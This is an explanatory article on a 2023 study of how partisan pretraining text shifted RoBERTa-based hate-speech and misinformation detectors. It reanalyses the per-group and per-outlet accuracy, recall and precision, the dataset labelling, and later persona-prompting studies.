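# Political Leaning and Unequal Detection of Hate Speech and Misinformation: The 2023 Study by Feng, Park, Liu and Tsvetkov

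## How the study built detectors with different political leanings

Online platforms use automatic classifiers to find hate speech and misinformation because human moderators cannot read every post. Developers usually start with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as posts marked hateful or not hateful. The language model's original training text comes from news sites, forums, books and encyclopedias, and much of it is ordinary, non-hateful political opinion.

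Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether training on text with a political leaning can make a detector treat groups of people unequally, for instance by missing more of the abuse aimed at one religion than at another. They trained copies of one language model on left-leaning or right-leaning text, turned each copy into a detector, and compared the detectors' mistakes.

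The four authors were Shangbin Feng and Yulia Tsvetkov of the University of Washington, Chan Young Park of Carnegie Mellon University and Yuhan Liu of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Their paper won a Best Paper Award at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. Tsvetkov was then Park's doctoral advisor, according to UT Austin iSchool's *Chan Park*. Park finished her PhD in 2024, held postdoctoral posts at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, and joined the University of Texas at Austin as an assistant professor in August 2026. UT Austin iSchool's *Chan Young Park, Jiaxin Pei Add to iSchool’s Human-Centered AI Expertise* (2026) describes her current work as fitting language models to particular communities and cultures instead of an "average" user.

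### The pipeline

Feng, Park, Liu and Tsvetkov started with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is small by present standards. During training, some of the words in a passage are hidden, and RoBERTa learns to predict them from the rest. The experiment then had three steps.

1. Continue the fill-in-the-blank training on one partisan collection of text. This is further pretraining. Four collections gave four partisan models: News-Left, News-Right, Reddit-Left and Reddit-Right.
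2. Fine-tune each of the four, and also an unmodified RoBERTa, on the same labelled examples of hate speech or misinformation.
3. Score the five detectors on examples held back from training, and then break the partisan models' scores down by the group attacked or the news outlet.

Further pretraining was already a standard technique. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested it in four fields, including biomedical papers and news, and found that a second round of pretraining on text from a task's own field improved results across eight classification tasks. Feng and colleagues kept most of those training settings but varied the political leaning of the text. The procedure took fairly little computing time. Further pretraining a RoBERTa model took about 48 hours on their cluster of 16 graphics processors, and fine-tuning took half an hour or less.

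The design is strong because all five detectors had the same starting model, labelled data and fine-tuning settings. Researchers often trace unfair detectors to prejudiced annotators or lopsided labelled data, but neither can explain a difference between News-Left and News-Right, because both models learned the task from identical labels. Any difference must come from the partisan text or from chance variation between training runs.

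The experiment can show that a partisan corpus changed a detector, but not which property of the text caused the change. Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets differ in the events they cover, the people they name and the words they use, as well as in their opinions. The opinions are a plausible cause, but the experiment does not separate them from the other differences.

### The partisan text

The news articles came from a collection that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had assembled in *POLITICS* to predict the ideology of texts. It contains articles on US politics that 11 American outlets published between January 2000 and June 2021. Liu and colleagues sorted the outlets using AllSides and another website that rates the political leaning of news media. They classed Daily Kos, the Huffington Post, CNN, the Washington Post and the New York Times as left, USA Today, the Associated Press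 and The Hill as centre, and the Washington Times, Fox News and Breitbart as right. The balanced version of the collection has about 780,000 articles each from the left and the right.

For Reddit, Feng and colleagues used existing lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums and downloaded posts from a public archive, roughly 800,000 from the left and 930,000 from the right. They describe all their corpora as similar in size, which seems true of the number of items but not of the amount of text. A Reddit post averages 45 to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the average news article has several hundred words. If the news models trained on the whole balanced collection, they had at least ten times as much text as the Reddit models. Comparing left with right within news, or within Reddit, is therefore safer than comparing a news model with a Reddit model.

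Before this training, the team ran a hate-speech classifier over the corpora and removed whatever it marked as potentially hateful. They did this partly to avoid building hateful models, and partly to learn whether "clean" text, neither overtly hateful nor toxic, could still produce unfair detectors. The classifier was itself a fine-tuned RoBERTa, so hateful posts that such a detector tends to miss presumably stayed in. It is therefore safer to call the corpora, particularly the Reddit posts, mostly clean.

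### Measuring the lean

To check that the partisan text had shifted the models' political leanings, Feng and colleagues gave them the political compass test. Its 62 statements place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from liberal to conservative, each running from -10 to 10. RoBERTa cannot hold a conversation, so the team followed each statement with a sentence that was missing its verb, such as "I ___ with this statement". They took the ten most likely words for the blank and separately added up the probabilities of agreeing words such as "support" and disagreeing words such as "oppose". They used the larger sum as the model's answer and counted it as strong if the two sums differed by more than 0.3.

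The largest shift they highlight is Reddit-Left's on the social axis, from 2.97 for the unmodified model to -3.03, a move of six points on a twenty-point scale from the conservative side to the liberal one. Models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on, but most shifts were small. Training for longer on more partisan text did not move the models to the extremes.

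RoBERTa's position on the social axis changed by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after training on news. On the economic axis, news had more effect, with an average change of 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit text. The 1.60 average is hard to reconcile with Reddit-Left's six-point move. With three Reddit corpora (left, right and centre), that move alone would put the average at 2 or more, unless moves in opposite directions cancelled out or the average included other models.

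That puzzle matters little for the detector experiment, which does not depend on exact compass positions. Later researchers found that compass scores shift with the wording of the prompt. "News-Right" is best read as the name of a training corpus, not as a claim that the model holds right-wing positions in any strong sense.

### The task data and the metrics

Both hate-speech datasets come from *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (Yoder, Ng and colleagues, 2022), which merged four existing collections of comments and posts from news sites, Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and more extreme forums. Human annotators had already labeled each hateful post with the group it attacked. The labels matter because a detector's score often fell from above 70 out of 100 to below 40 when Yoder and colleagues trained it on hate against one group and tested it on hate against another. Abuse of Jews and abuse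 of women, for example, share little vocabulary, so a detector can be good at finding one and poor at finding the other.

| Dataset | Items | Make-up | Items held back for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-Identity | 159,872 | 30% hateful; ten target groups | 63,952 |
| Hate-Demographic | 276,872 | 30% hateful; race or ethnicity, gender or sexuality, religion | 110,736 |
| Misinformation | 29,556 | close to half fake, half true | 5,911 |

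Yoder and colleagues chose the 30% share and resampled the posts to reach it. They also counted some posts more than once. They used a source's posts up to twice when it had too little hate against some group, and they put a post attacking Chinese women in the sets for both Asian people and women. The non-hateful posts in a group's set carried either that group's label or no group label, so they were not necessarily about that group.

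The groups are very unequal in size. The test portion has 18,624 posts for women and 11,776 for Black people, but only 1,560 for white people, 1,232 for men and 1,224 for Christians. Fewer than 400 of the posts for men are hateful, so a few posts can change the score for that group.

Feng and colleagues credit the misinformation set to a 2017 dataset of claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Once they divide its test items among news outlets, the groups are much smaller still.

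Four measures of success come up repeatedly, and a detector can do well on one but poorly on another. Suppose a detector is run on 100 posts, of which 30 are hateful. It flags 28, and 21 of those are hateful.

- Accuracy is the share of all posts that it labels correctly. It got 21 hateful posts and 63 harmless ones right, so accuracy is 84%.
- Recall is the share of the hateful posts that it catches: 21 of 30, or 70%.
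- Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 21 of 28, or 75%. The other seven flags are false alarms.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares it labels correctly in each class. Here that is 70% of the hateful posts and 90% of the harmless ones, which averages to 80%.

Balanced accuracy is useful because harmless posts outnumber hateful ones. A detector that never flagged anything would have 70% accuracy on these posts but only 50% balanced accuracy. Feng and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

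### Overall scores

On the tasks as a whole, the five detectors look much alike. These are the balanced accuracies, in percent, from Feng and colleagues:

| Model | Hate-Identity | Hate-Demographic | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified RoBERTa | 88.74 | 90.26 | 88.80 |
| News-Left | 88.75 | 90.19 | 88.61 |
| Reddit-Left | 88.78 | 89.95 | 87.84 |
| News-Right | 88.45 | 89.30 | 86.51 |
| Reddit-Right | 88.34 | 89.87 | 86.01 |

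On Hate-Identity, the best and worst models are 0.44 points apart, and the paper reports margins of error of 0.2 to 0.4 points for these scores. Someone choosing a hate-speech detector by these scores alone would have no reason to prefer one model over another.

On misinformation, however, Reddit-Right trails unmodified RoBERTa by 2.79 points, making about a quarter more errors, and News-Right trails it by 2.29 points. In their introduction, Feng et al. call overall performance "consistent" across the models, which fits the hate speech results. Their results section describes Reddit-Right as "greatly trailing" unmodified RoBERTa, which is closer to accurate for misinformation.

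Partisan pretraining mostly did not help. Of the twelve partisan scores in the table, only two beat unmodified RoBERTa, by 0.01 and 0.04 points. On F1, the only statistically significant gain was Reddit-Left's on Hate-Identity, from 81.15 to 81.77. The significance marks deserve some caution because, on Hate-Demographic, the paper marks Reddit-Right's F1 of 83.28 as significantly different from the unmodified model's 83.79, but not News-Right's 82.76. News-Right's score is lower than Reddit-Right's and has a smaller margin of error.

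The lack of improvement is a little surprising after the gains that Gururangan and colleagues reported. Their method relied on text from the same field as the task, and Reddit posts are a poor match for a test built on news, which may explain part of the result. This mismatch cannot fully explain it, because News-Right was trained on news and still lost more than two points on misinformation, while News-Left lost almost nothing.

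Feng and colleagues collected centrist news and posts from non-political Reddit forums and measured how this text moved RoBERTa on the political compass, but they did not turn the resulting models into detectors. Such detectors would have helped separate the effect of extra training on any news or Reddit text from the effect of the text's political slant. Any gap between a partisan model and unmodified RoBERTa combines both effects. Comparisons between left-leaning and right-leaning models avoid this problem.

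The paper includes unmodified RoBERTa in the overall results and in a few example posts, but its table of accuracy by target group and news outlet covers only the four partisan models. If News-Left does better than News-Right on posts about some group, the table can't show whether the left-leaning text improved the detector or the right-leaning text made it worse.

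## Hate speech: which groups each model judged more accurately

Similar overall scores can hide unequal treatment, because a detector that does worse on abuse of Muslims may do better on abuse of Christians. Feng and colleagues therefore scored the four partisan models separately on each of the ten target groups in Hate-Identity. They report that left-leaning models perform better on hate against minorities such as LGBTQ+ and Black people, while right-leaning models tend to do better on hate against dominant groups such as men and white people.

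The study's accuracy figures mostly support this. But the left-leaning models are more accurate on hate speech against minorities mainly because they raise fewer false alarms. They detect no more of the hate speech against most of these groups than the right-leaning models do, and noticeably less of it against Jews and women.

### Accuracy for each group

The table gives each model's accuracy in percent. The last column is the average of the two left-leaning models minus the average of the two right-leaning ones.

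| Target group | News-Left | Reddit-Left | News-Right | Reddit-Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latinx people | 91.28 | 91.15 | 89.97 | 89.31 | +1.6 |
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 | +1.5 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 | +1.4 |
| Muslims | 89.98 | 89.90 | 88.68 | 89.26 | +1.0 |
| Asian people | 91.55 | 90.66 | 90.62 | 89.72 | +0.9 |
| Women | 86.81 | 87.42 | 86.44 | 86.03 | +0.9 |
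| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 | +0.6 |
| Jews | 89.85 | 89.50 | 89.74 | 89.00 | +0.3 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 | −0.9 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 | −0.9 |

Yoder and colleagues class men, Christians and white people as socially dominant in the English-speaking societies that most of the posts come from. The left-leaning models score higher on average for the other seven groups, though only slightly higher for Jews.

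The news models fit the paper's claim exactly. News-Left is more accurate than News-Right on all seven marginalized groups and less accurate on all three dominant ones. The Reddit models fit less well because Reddit-Left not only leads on the seven marginalized groups but also ties with Reddit-Right on Christians and beats it by 2.5 points on men. Men are the clearest exception, since News-Right has the best score for them and Reddit-Right the worst.

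Feng and colleagues give margins of error for the overall scores but not for individual groups. In a later summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they refer to "significantly different behaviors" toward different groups, although in the paper they tested only the overall scores for significance.

The size of a test set is a rough guide to how reliable its scores are. Sampling error alone is about ±0.6 points for Black people and ±1.9 points for men, who have far fewer test posts. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than these margins suggest, because all the models judged the same posts. The left-leaning models' average lead on Black people amounts to about 170 posts. The right-leaning models' average lead on white people amounts to about 14 posts, and News-Left and News-Right differ by two posts on that group.

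Training also adds randomness, since two copies of a model trained the same way will not make identical mistakes. The scores for men and white people correspond to whole numbers of posts (News-Left's 85.63% for men, for example, is 1,055 out of 1,232), so they probably come from a single trained copy of each model, not an average over several. The gaps for the larger minority groups seem reliable enough to take seriously, but the results for dominant groups are less reliable.

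### Missed hate and false alarms

Accuracy counts a missed hateful post and a wrongly flagged harmless one as equally bad. For the people involved they are quite different. A missed post leaves abuse online for its targets to read, while a false alarm can take down something harmless. Feng and colleagues report recall and precision for each group in an appendix, which makes it possible to tell the two mistakes apart. These are the averages for each pair of models, in percent:

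| Target group | Recall, left | Recall, right | Precision, left | Precision, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latinx people | 87.5 | 88.1 | 84.2 | 79.9 |
| Black people | 85.8 | 86.3 | 81.6 | 77.8 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 84.0 | 83.9 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Muslims | 85.8 | 87.4 | 81.4 | 78.1 |
| Asian people | 87.5 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 81.6 |
| Women | 76.5 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 75.7 |
| Men | 72.4 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 76.1 |
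| Jews | 85.2 | 88.6 | 81.9 | 79.3 |
| Christians | 74.1 | 80.6 | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| White people | 74.1 | 72.8 | 78.2 | 81.5 |

The right-leaning pair has higher recall for seven of the ten groups, including Black people, Muslims, Jews and women. The left-leaning pair has higher precision for every group except white people. The right-leaning detectors flag more posts overall, including slightly more hateful posts and many more harmless ones.

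To see how this produces the accuracy gap, take 10,000 posts with the same make-up as the test set for Black people. About 3,020 of them would be hateful. The published percentages then imply the following counts, which the paper itself does not give:

| Model | Hateful posts missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-Left | about 463 | about 545 | about 1,008 |
| Reddit-Right | about 381 | about 817 | about 1,198 |

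Reddit-Right catches 82 more hateful posts than News-Left but wrongly flags 272 more harmless ones, which makes it the less accurate model. A moderator who mainly wanted to leave less anti-Black abuse online would still choose it. News-Left's lead on this group is 1.9 points in accuracy and about 0.6 in balanced accuracy.

The choice also depends on how common hate is. Hateful posts make up 30% of this dataset, probably a far higher share than on most platforms. If only 100 of the 10,000 posts were hateful, and the harmless ones resembled those in the test set, News-Left would catch about 85 hateful posts and raise 770 false alarms, while Reddit-Right would catch about 87 and raise 1,160. Few moderators would accept nearly 400 extra false alarms to catch two or three more hateful posts.

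Some of these differences might disappear if the cut-off for flagging posts were changed. A detector scores each post and flags those above the cut-off, so lowering it raises both recall and the number of false alarms. Reddit-Right differs from News-Left in this way on the test set for Black people. Feng and colleagues do not report results at other cut-offs, so it is hard to know how much of the gap reflects a better ability to tell hateful posts from harmless ones.

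For two groups, though, a different cut-off is an unlikely explanation, because one model does at least as well on both measures. These groups are the best evidence for the paper's claim. News-Left and News-Right catch the same share of hate against LGBTQ+ people, 82.77%, but News-Left's precision is 83.30% and News-Right's is 79.78%. Reddit-Left also beats Reddit-Right on both measures for this group. For Christians, News-Right does better, catching 81.69% of the hate to News-Left's 74.08%, with almost equal precision. Of the 355 hateful posts about Christians, each left-leaning model misses 92, while News-Right misses 65 and Reddit-Right 73.

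The right-leaning models are more accurate on hate speech against white people, although on average they detect slightly less of it. Their lead comes from Reddit-Left's low precision of 75.62%, compared with more than 80% for each of the other three models.

Yoder and colleagues note that hate-speech classifiers often learn to treat the mere mention of an identity as a sign of hate, which could explain such false alarms. If a partisan corpus often mentions a group in hostile passages, a detector built on it might wrongly flag harmless posts that name the group. That would fit both the right-leaning models' false alarms for minorities and Reddit-Left's for white people. Nobody has tested this explanation on the 2023 models, and it can account for only some of the mistakes, because many of the harmless posts in a group's test set may not mention the group. For the same reason, Reddit-Right's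 false alarms in the test set for Black people do not show that it suppresses discussion of Black people in particular.

### How the authors describe the difference

Summaries of the study tend to suggest that left-leaning models catch more hate against minorities. In *Research Statement*, Park writes that left-leaning models showed "increased sensitivity" to hate against minorities such as women and LGBTQ+ people, and right-leaning models greater sensitivity to hate against "white Christian men". If "sensitivity" has its statistical meaning, recall, the summary is mostly wrong. The right-leaning pair catches more of the hate against women, by 2.3 points, and the two pairs catch the same share of the hate against LGBTQ+ people. The right-leaning pair catches more of the hate against Christians and men, but less of the hate against white people. If Park meant only that the models were more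 accurate, the summary is much closer to the results, apart from the split result for men. The study scored white people, Christians and men separately and did not test white Christian men as a category.

All four models catch a larger share of the hate against women than of the hate against men. This is the opposite of a hypothetical in the paper, where a detector is more sensitive to offensive content about men, so women see more toxic content. News-Left would leave the most abuse of women online, missing about 1,400 of the roughly 5,500 hateful posts in the test set for women. Reddit-Right misses about 1,100.

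The example posts may have contributed to the misunderstanding. Feng and colleagues print fifteen hate-speech examples, all of them hateful posts that some of the models missed. In ten of the fifteen, a right-leaning model made the mistake. The examples include no false alarms, which account for most of the accuracy gap on minorities. One post complains that supporters of "race mixing" with Asian people have corrupted the alt-right, and calls for a new nationalism. Both left-leaning models flagged it, but both right-leaning models missed it. Another is a joke accusing priests of sexually abusing children, which only the right-leaning models flagged.

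The partisan text did lead to unequal errors, and Feng et al. are right that the overall scores conceal them. But replacing a right-leaning detector with a left-leaning one from this study would mainly reduce wrongful flagging, and probably wouldn't catch more abuse of minorities.

Differences between groups are also larger than differences between models. Each model's recall is 13 to 18 points higher on its best group than on its worst, while the four models differ by at most 7.6 points on any one group. A shortage of examples probably explains part of the gap between groups, since the training sets for men, Christians and white people have only about 1,800 to 2,300 posts each. But it cannot explain the low recall for women, who have the largest training set, with 27,960 posts.

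### Later tests with political personas

Three later studies looked for similar effects with persona prompting, in which a model is told to answer as a person described in the prompt. This changes the politics the model expresses without retraining it.

*SubData* (Bernardelle, Fröhling and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of the group pattern. The researchers assembled posts about the same ten groups from ten existing datasets, drew 2,500 for each group, and had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters judge them under 20 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning personas. Left-leaning personas flagged more posts for every group in every model. The researchers had expected them to flag more hate against minorities, and right-leaning personas to flag more against majority groups. With Mistral, left-leaning personas flagged 52.3% of the posts targeting white people and right-leaning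 personas flagged 44.0%. For posts targeting Christians, the figures were 20.2% and 16.7%. The differences in the other two models were much smaller. Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that left-leaning personas make a model stricter in general rather than more protective of particular groups. They measured only how often the models flagged posts, so their results cannot show whether the extra flags were correct.

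Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, also used Hate-Identity, a labeled dataset. They gave the political compass test to models playing 200,000 synthetic personas, picked 400 personas that produced extreme positions for each model, and had the models judge 10,000 of the dataset's test posts under those personas. Average accuracy barely changed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, it was 78.0% without a persona and 78.3% with one.

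The flagging rate varied more, with Llama-3.1-70B flagging 36.7% of posts under left-libertarian personas and 31.5% under right-authoritarian ones. Recall was 83.5% and 73.8% respectively, while precision stayed close to 50%, so about half of all flags were false alarms in both cases. As in the 2023 study, the overall score stayed stable while the kind of mistake changed. In Qwen2.5-32B, however, left-authoritarian personas flagged slightly fewer posts than right-authoritarian ones.

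Civelli and colleagues found partisan favoritism when posts attacked political groups. They compared how left and right personas judged 688 Reddit posts, all labeled hateful. With Llama-3.1-70B, left personas flagged 69.6% of the attacks on liberals, and right personas flagged 51.0%. For attacks on Republicans, the figures were 55.5% and 68.0%. The odds that a left persona flagged a post, divided by the odds that a right persona did, were 2.19 for attacks on liberals and 0.59 for attacks on Republicans. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern, but with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, left personas flagged more of the attacks on both sides.

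Gianluca Demartini, who led the team, said in the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) that larger models seem to absorb ideological framings rather than smooth them out. That is plausible, but with three text models from two families, it is hard to separate the effect of size from other differences. This favoritism is the closest match in the later studies to the 2023 claim that each side is better at spotting attacks on its own, though it concerns political camps rather than races, religions or genders.

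Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on a balanced selection from Hate-Identity, with 666 hateful and 666 harmless posts for each group. They varied both the persona and the wording of the instructions to separate political effects from effects of phrasing. Across political personas and their wordings, a model's average predicted probability of hate had a standard deviation of at most 0.13. The researchers call persona effects modest compared with the effects of model size and target group.

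Feng and colleagues measured accuracy for each targeted group by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, regardless of the cut-off score for labelling a post hateful. Averaged over the eight models, AUC was lowest for hate speech against women (0.57) and Black people (0.58), and highest for hate speech against LGBTQ+ people (0.69) and Christians (0.67).

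Persona effects and group differences can be compared only loosely. Shifts in predicted probability and gaps in AUC are on different scales, and Debevc and colleagues measured AUC by group only without personas. They also pooled all ten groups when they measured the effect of personas. If a persona made a model stricter about abuse of women and more lenient about abuse of men, the two changes could cancel out. Their results are therefore little evidence of whether political slant favors particular groups, and they have left a direct test to a later revision.

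None of these studies strictly replicates the 2023 experiment, because they used prompting instead of pretraining. The direction of over-flagging also differs. The 2023 precision and recall figures imply that the right-leaning pair flagged more posts for all seven marginalized groups. Bernardelle and colleagues describe the 2023 result the other way around, as left-leaning models flagging more content that targets minorities, which would match their own finding. One likely reason the results differ is that a model given a persona prompt is meant to imitate what a certain kind of person would call hateful, while the 2023 detectors all learned what to call hateful from the same labels. The partisan text could affect their judgments only through associations that survived that training.

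## Misinformation: whether each model was harder on the other side's news

For misinformation, Feng and colleagues grouped the test articles by news outlet. They report that left-leaning models are stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and less sensitive to misinformation from left-leaning ones such as CNN and the New York Times, and that right-leaning models show the opposite pattern.

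The scores tend to show each model being harder on the other side's news, but the evidence is much weaker than for hate speech because most of the gaps depend on a handful of articles. The labels are a bigger problem, because "fake" in this dataset almost certainly describes a politician's claim that was used to find the article in a web search, not the article itself.

### Accuracy for each outlet

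The table gives each model's accuracy in percent. The paper classifies the first five outlets as left-leaning and the last five as right-leaning. The last column is the average accuracy of the two left-leaning models minus that of the two right-leaning ones. If the claim is right, this difference should be negative for left-leaning outlets and positive for right-leaning ones.

| Outlet | Articles (implied) | News-Left | Reddit-Left | News-Right | Reddit-Right | Left minus right |
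|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffington Post | 142 | 89.44 | 88.73 | 89.44 | 90.85 | −1.1 |
| New York Times | 158 | 86.08 | 83.54 | 86.71 | 86.71 | −1.9 |
| CNN | 185 | 87.57 | 84.86 | 89.19 | 90.81 | −3.8 |
| NPR | 77 | 89.61 | 92.21 | 90.91 | 84.42 | +3.2 |
| Guardian | 45 | 82.22 | 84.44 | 86.67 | 84.44 | −2.2 |
| Fox | 87 | 93.10 | 89.66 | 88.51 | 91.95 | +1.1 |
| Washington Examiner | 28 | 92.86 | 96.43 | 85.71 | 96.43 | +3.6 |
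| Breitbart | 46 | 91.30 | 80.43 | 89.13 | 84.78 | −1.1 |
| Washington Times | 34 | 82.35 | 91.18 | 82.35 | 85.29 | +2.9 |
| National Review | 27 | 96.30 | 96.30 | 92.59 | 96.30 | +1.9 |

Eight of the ten outlets fit the pattern of models being harder on the other side's news. The exceptions are Breitbart and NPR, the American public radio network. On Breitbart, News-Left has the best score of the four models and Reddit-Left the worst. The 11-point gap between these two left-leaning models is larger than any gap between a left-leaning and a right-leaning model on any outlet.

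### How few articles lie behind the percentages

The paper does not give the number of test articles for each outlet, but the scores are enough to work it out. For the Washington Examiner, 96.43% is 27 out of 28 and 85.71% is 24 out of 28. Reddit-Right's 90.81% on CNN is 168 out of 185, and News-Left's 93.10% on Fox is 81 out of 87. These totals are the smallest that fit the scores. They also fit the precision and recall figures in the paper's appendix for every model and outlet, so they are very likely correct.

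Counted in articles, the left-leaning pair's 3.6-point lead on the Washington Examiner amounts to one article. On each of the five right-leaning outlets, the two pairs' averages differ by one article or less. The largest difference is on CNN, where the right-leaning pair gets seven more articles right.

Few of these gaps are large enough on their own to rule out chance. The strongest evidence of a real difference is Reddit-Right's lead of 11 CNN articles over Reddit-Left, but its strength depends on how many CNN articles the two models disagreed about, which the paper does not report. If they disagreed about 25 or fewer, two equally good models would produce a split this lopsided less than 5% of the time. Chance remains a reasonable explanation if they disagreed about many more. Even in the first case, one gap of this size among ten outlets would not be very surprising.

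The direction of the gaps is better evidence than their size. If the direction were random for each outlet, eight or more of the ten would match the prediction about 5% of the time. The two news models fit the prediction even more closely. They tie on the Huffington Post and the Washington Times, and on the other eight outlets, including NPR and Breitbart, the gap is only one to four articles but always goes in the predicted direction. The probability of all eight doing so by chance is 1 in 256.

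The Reddit models' results fit the claim on four outlets, tie on three and contradict it on NPR, Fox and Breitbart. Across the five right-leaning outlets, Reddit-Right classifies two more articles correctly than Reddit-Left. So partisan news text may have a small real effect, but the same result doesn't show up with partisan Reddit text.

Familiarity with the outlets would not by itself explain the news result. News-Left was trained on articles from three of the five left-leaning outlets in the table, and News-Right on articles from three of the five right-leaning ones. If exposure to an outlet made its articles easier to judge, each model should have done better on its own side's outlets.

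The ten outlets also supply only about 829 of the 5,911 test articles, or 14%. On these articles, the two right-leaning models were correct 88.7% of the time and the two left-leaning models 87.9%. On the whole test set, the right-leaning models trail by about two points of balanced accuracy. Their lower accuracy therefore comes mostly from the other 86% of the articles, which the paper does not break down by outlet.

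### Missed fakes and false alarms

"Less sensitive to misinformation" suggests that a model lets more fake articles through. But lower accuracy can also come from flagging true articles, as it often did with hate speech. The precision and recall figures imply these numbers of mistakes:

| Model | Left-leaning outlets: missed, of 264 fake | Left-leaning outlets: false alarms, of 343 true | Right-leaning outlets: missed, of 111 fake | Right-leaning outlets: false alarms, of 111 true |
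|---|---|---|---|---|
| News-Left | 50 | 26 | 9 | 10 |
| Reddit-Left | 55 | 28 | 15 | 8 |
| News-Right | 46 | 23 | 15 | 12 |
| Reddit-Right | 55 | 15 | 13 | 8 |

On left-leaning outlets, the right-leaning pair makes ten fewer mistakes on average than the left-leaning pair, with eight fewer false alarms and two fewer missed fakes. Reddit-Left and Reddit-Right miss the same number of fakes, and Reddit-Right does better only because it wrongly flags fewer true articles. The left-leaning pair flags slightly more articles from these outlets, about 239 to the right-leaning pair's 233, so it does not seem to be more lenient toward them.

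The paper's description fits CNN best. Of CNN's 84 fake articles, News-Left detects 68 and Reddit-Left 65, while News-Right detects 71 and Reddit-Right 70. The description doesn't fit the New York Times, the paper's other example, where both news models detect 48 of the 62 fakes, Reddit-Left detects 46 and Reddit-Right 45. Feng and colleagues later write that right-leaning pretraining makes a model better at spotting factual inconsistencies in New York Times articles, but it instead made the models less likely to flag true articles as fake.

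On right-leaning outlets, the two left-leaning models miss an average of 12 fakes and the two right-leaning models 14. Fox accounts for little of this difference. Of its 44 fakes, News-Left catches 40, News-Right 39 and the two Reddit models 38 each.

The news models again fit the claim better than the Reddit models. News-Left misses four more fake articles from left-leaning outlets than News-Right does, and six fewer from right-leaning outlets. Those ten articles are the main evidence for the claim that partisan text makes a model more lenient toward its own side's misinformation.

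### What "fake" means in this dataset

Feng and colleagues say they used the standard PolitiFact dataset, which they describe as including the source of the news articles, and they cite Wang (2017), *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*. Wang's dataset does not match that description. It contains 12,836 short statements, averaging about 18 tokens, from sources such as speeches, interviews, advertisements and tweets. It records who made each statement and that person's party, but has no articles or news outlets. The 2023 study's misinformation set has 29,556 items, and the examples that study gives are passages of roughly 100 words from web pages.

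Another collection, from *DeClarE* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2018), matches exactly. *DeClarE* describes a system that checks a claim by reading web articles about it. Popat and colleagues took 3,568 claims that PolitiFact had rated before December 2017, searched Bing for each one and retrieved the top 30 results with their sources' names. They then cut each article to the 100 words most relevant to the claim and discarded articles that were not relevant enough or came from PolitiFact itself, which left 29,556 articles.

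The format also matches. *Hierarchical Multi-head Attentive Network for Evidence-aware Fake News Detection* (2021), which uses the same articles, mentions that Popat and colleagues released them in lower case and without punctuation, and the misinformation examples in the 2023 paper look the same. Feng and colleagues don't cite Popat and colleagues, so the identification rests on the count and the format, but both are very unlikely to match by chance.

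The origin matters because of how Popat and colleagues labeled the articles. They counted PolitiFact's ratings of "true", "mostly true" and "half true" as true, and "mostly false", "false" and "pants on fire" as false. They then gave each article the label of the claim they had searched for, whether the article repeated the claim, refuted it or was about something else. These labels suited their system, which judged a claim by combining evidence from several articles, but they don't suit a study of misinformation in the news, because a careful article debunking a false claim gets the label "fake".

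The 84 "fake" CNN articles are probably articles that Bing returned for claims PolitiFact had rated false. Some may repeat the false claim and others may correct it, so when a model labels one of them true, it may be misclassifying misinformation or correctly classifying accurate reporting.

### The Trump and Sanders examples

Feng and colleagues illustrate their finding with two passages labeled "fake", one involving comments by Donald Trump and the other comments by Bernie Sanders. The left-leaning models flagged only the Trump passage, and the right-leaning models flagged only the Sanders passage. Feng and colleagues write that the models show double standards about inaccuracies in the two politicians' comments.

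The Trump passage says that crime in America's largest cities had been falling for two decades, and that Trump seized on isolated increases to claim an epidemic. It quotes his tweet that crime was "reaching record levels". PolitiFact rated that tweet Pants on Fire, its lowest rating, and Jacobson (2016), in *Donald Trump is wrong that 'inner-city crime is reaching record levels'*, explained that violent crime in large cities had declined since the early to mid-1990s. The passage makes the same point as the fact-check. The right-leaning models labeled the passage true, which is a fair judgment of the article, but the paper counts it as a mistake. It is also a strange example of leniency toward Trump, since the passage criticizes him.

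In the other passage, from a Democratic debate in Flint, Michigan, Sanders says residents pay three times more for poisoned water than he pays for clean water in Burlington, Vermont. The left-leaning models classified this as true, which the paper counts as a mistake, but PolitiFact had rated the claim Mostly True. Gillin (2016), in *Bernie Sanders has a point*, found that the average annual bill in January 2015 was $910 in Flint and $321 in Burlington. The Flint bill fell to $770 after a judge ordered a rate cut that August. Under Popat and colleagues' rule, the claim belongs in the true class. Bing most likely returned the debate passage for a different claim that PolitiFact had rated false.

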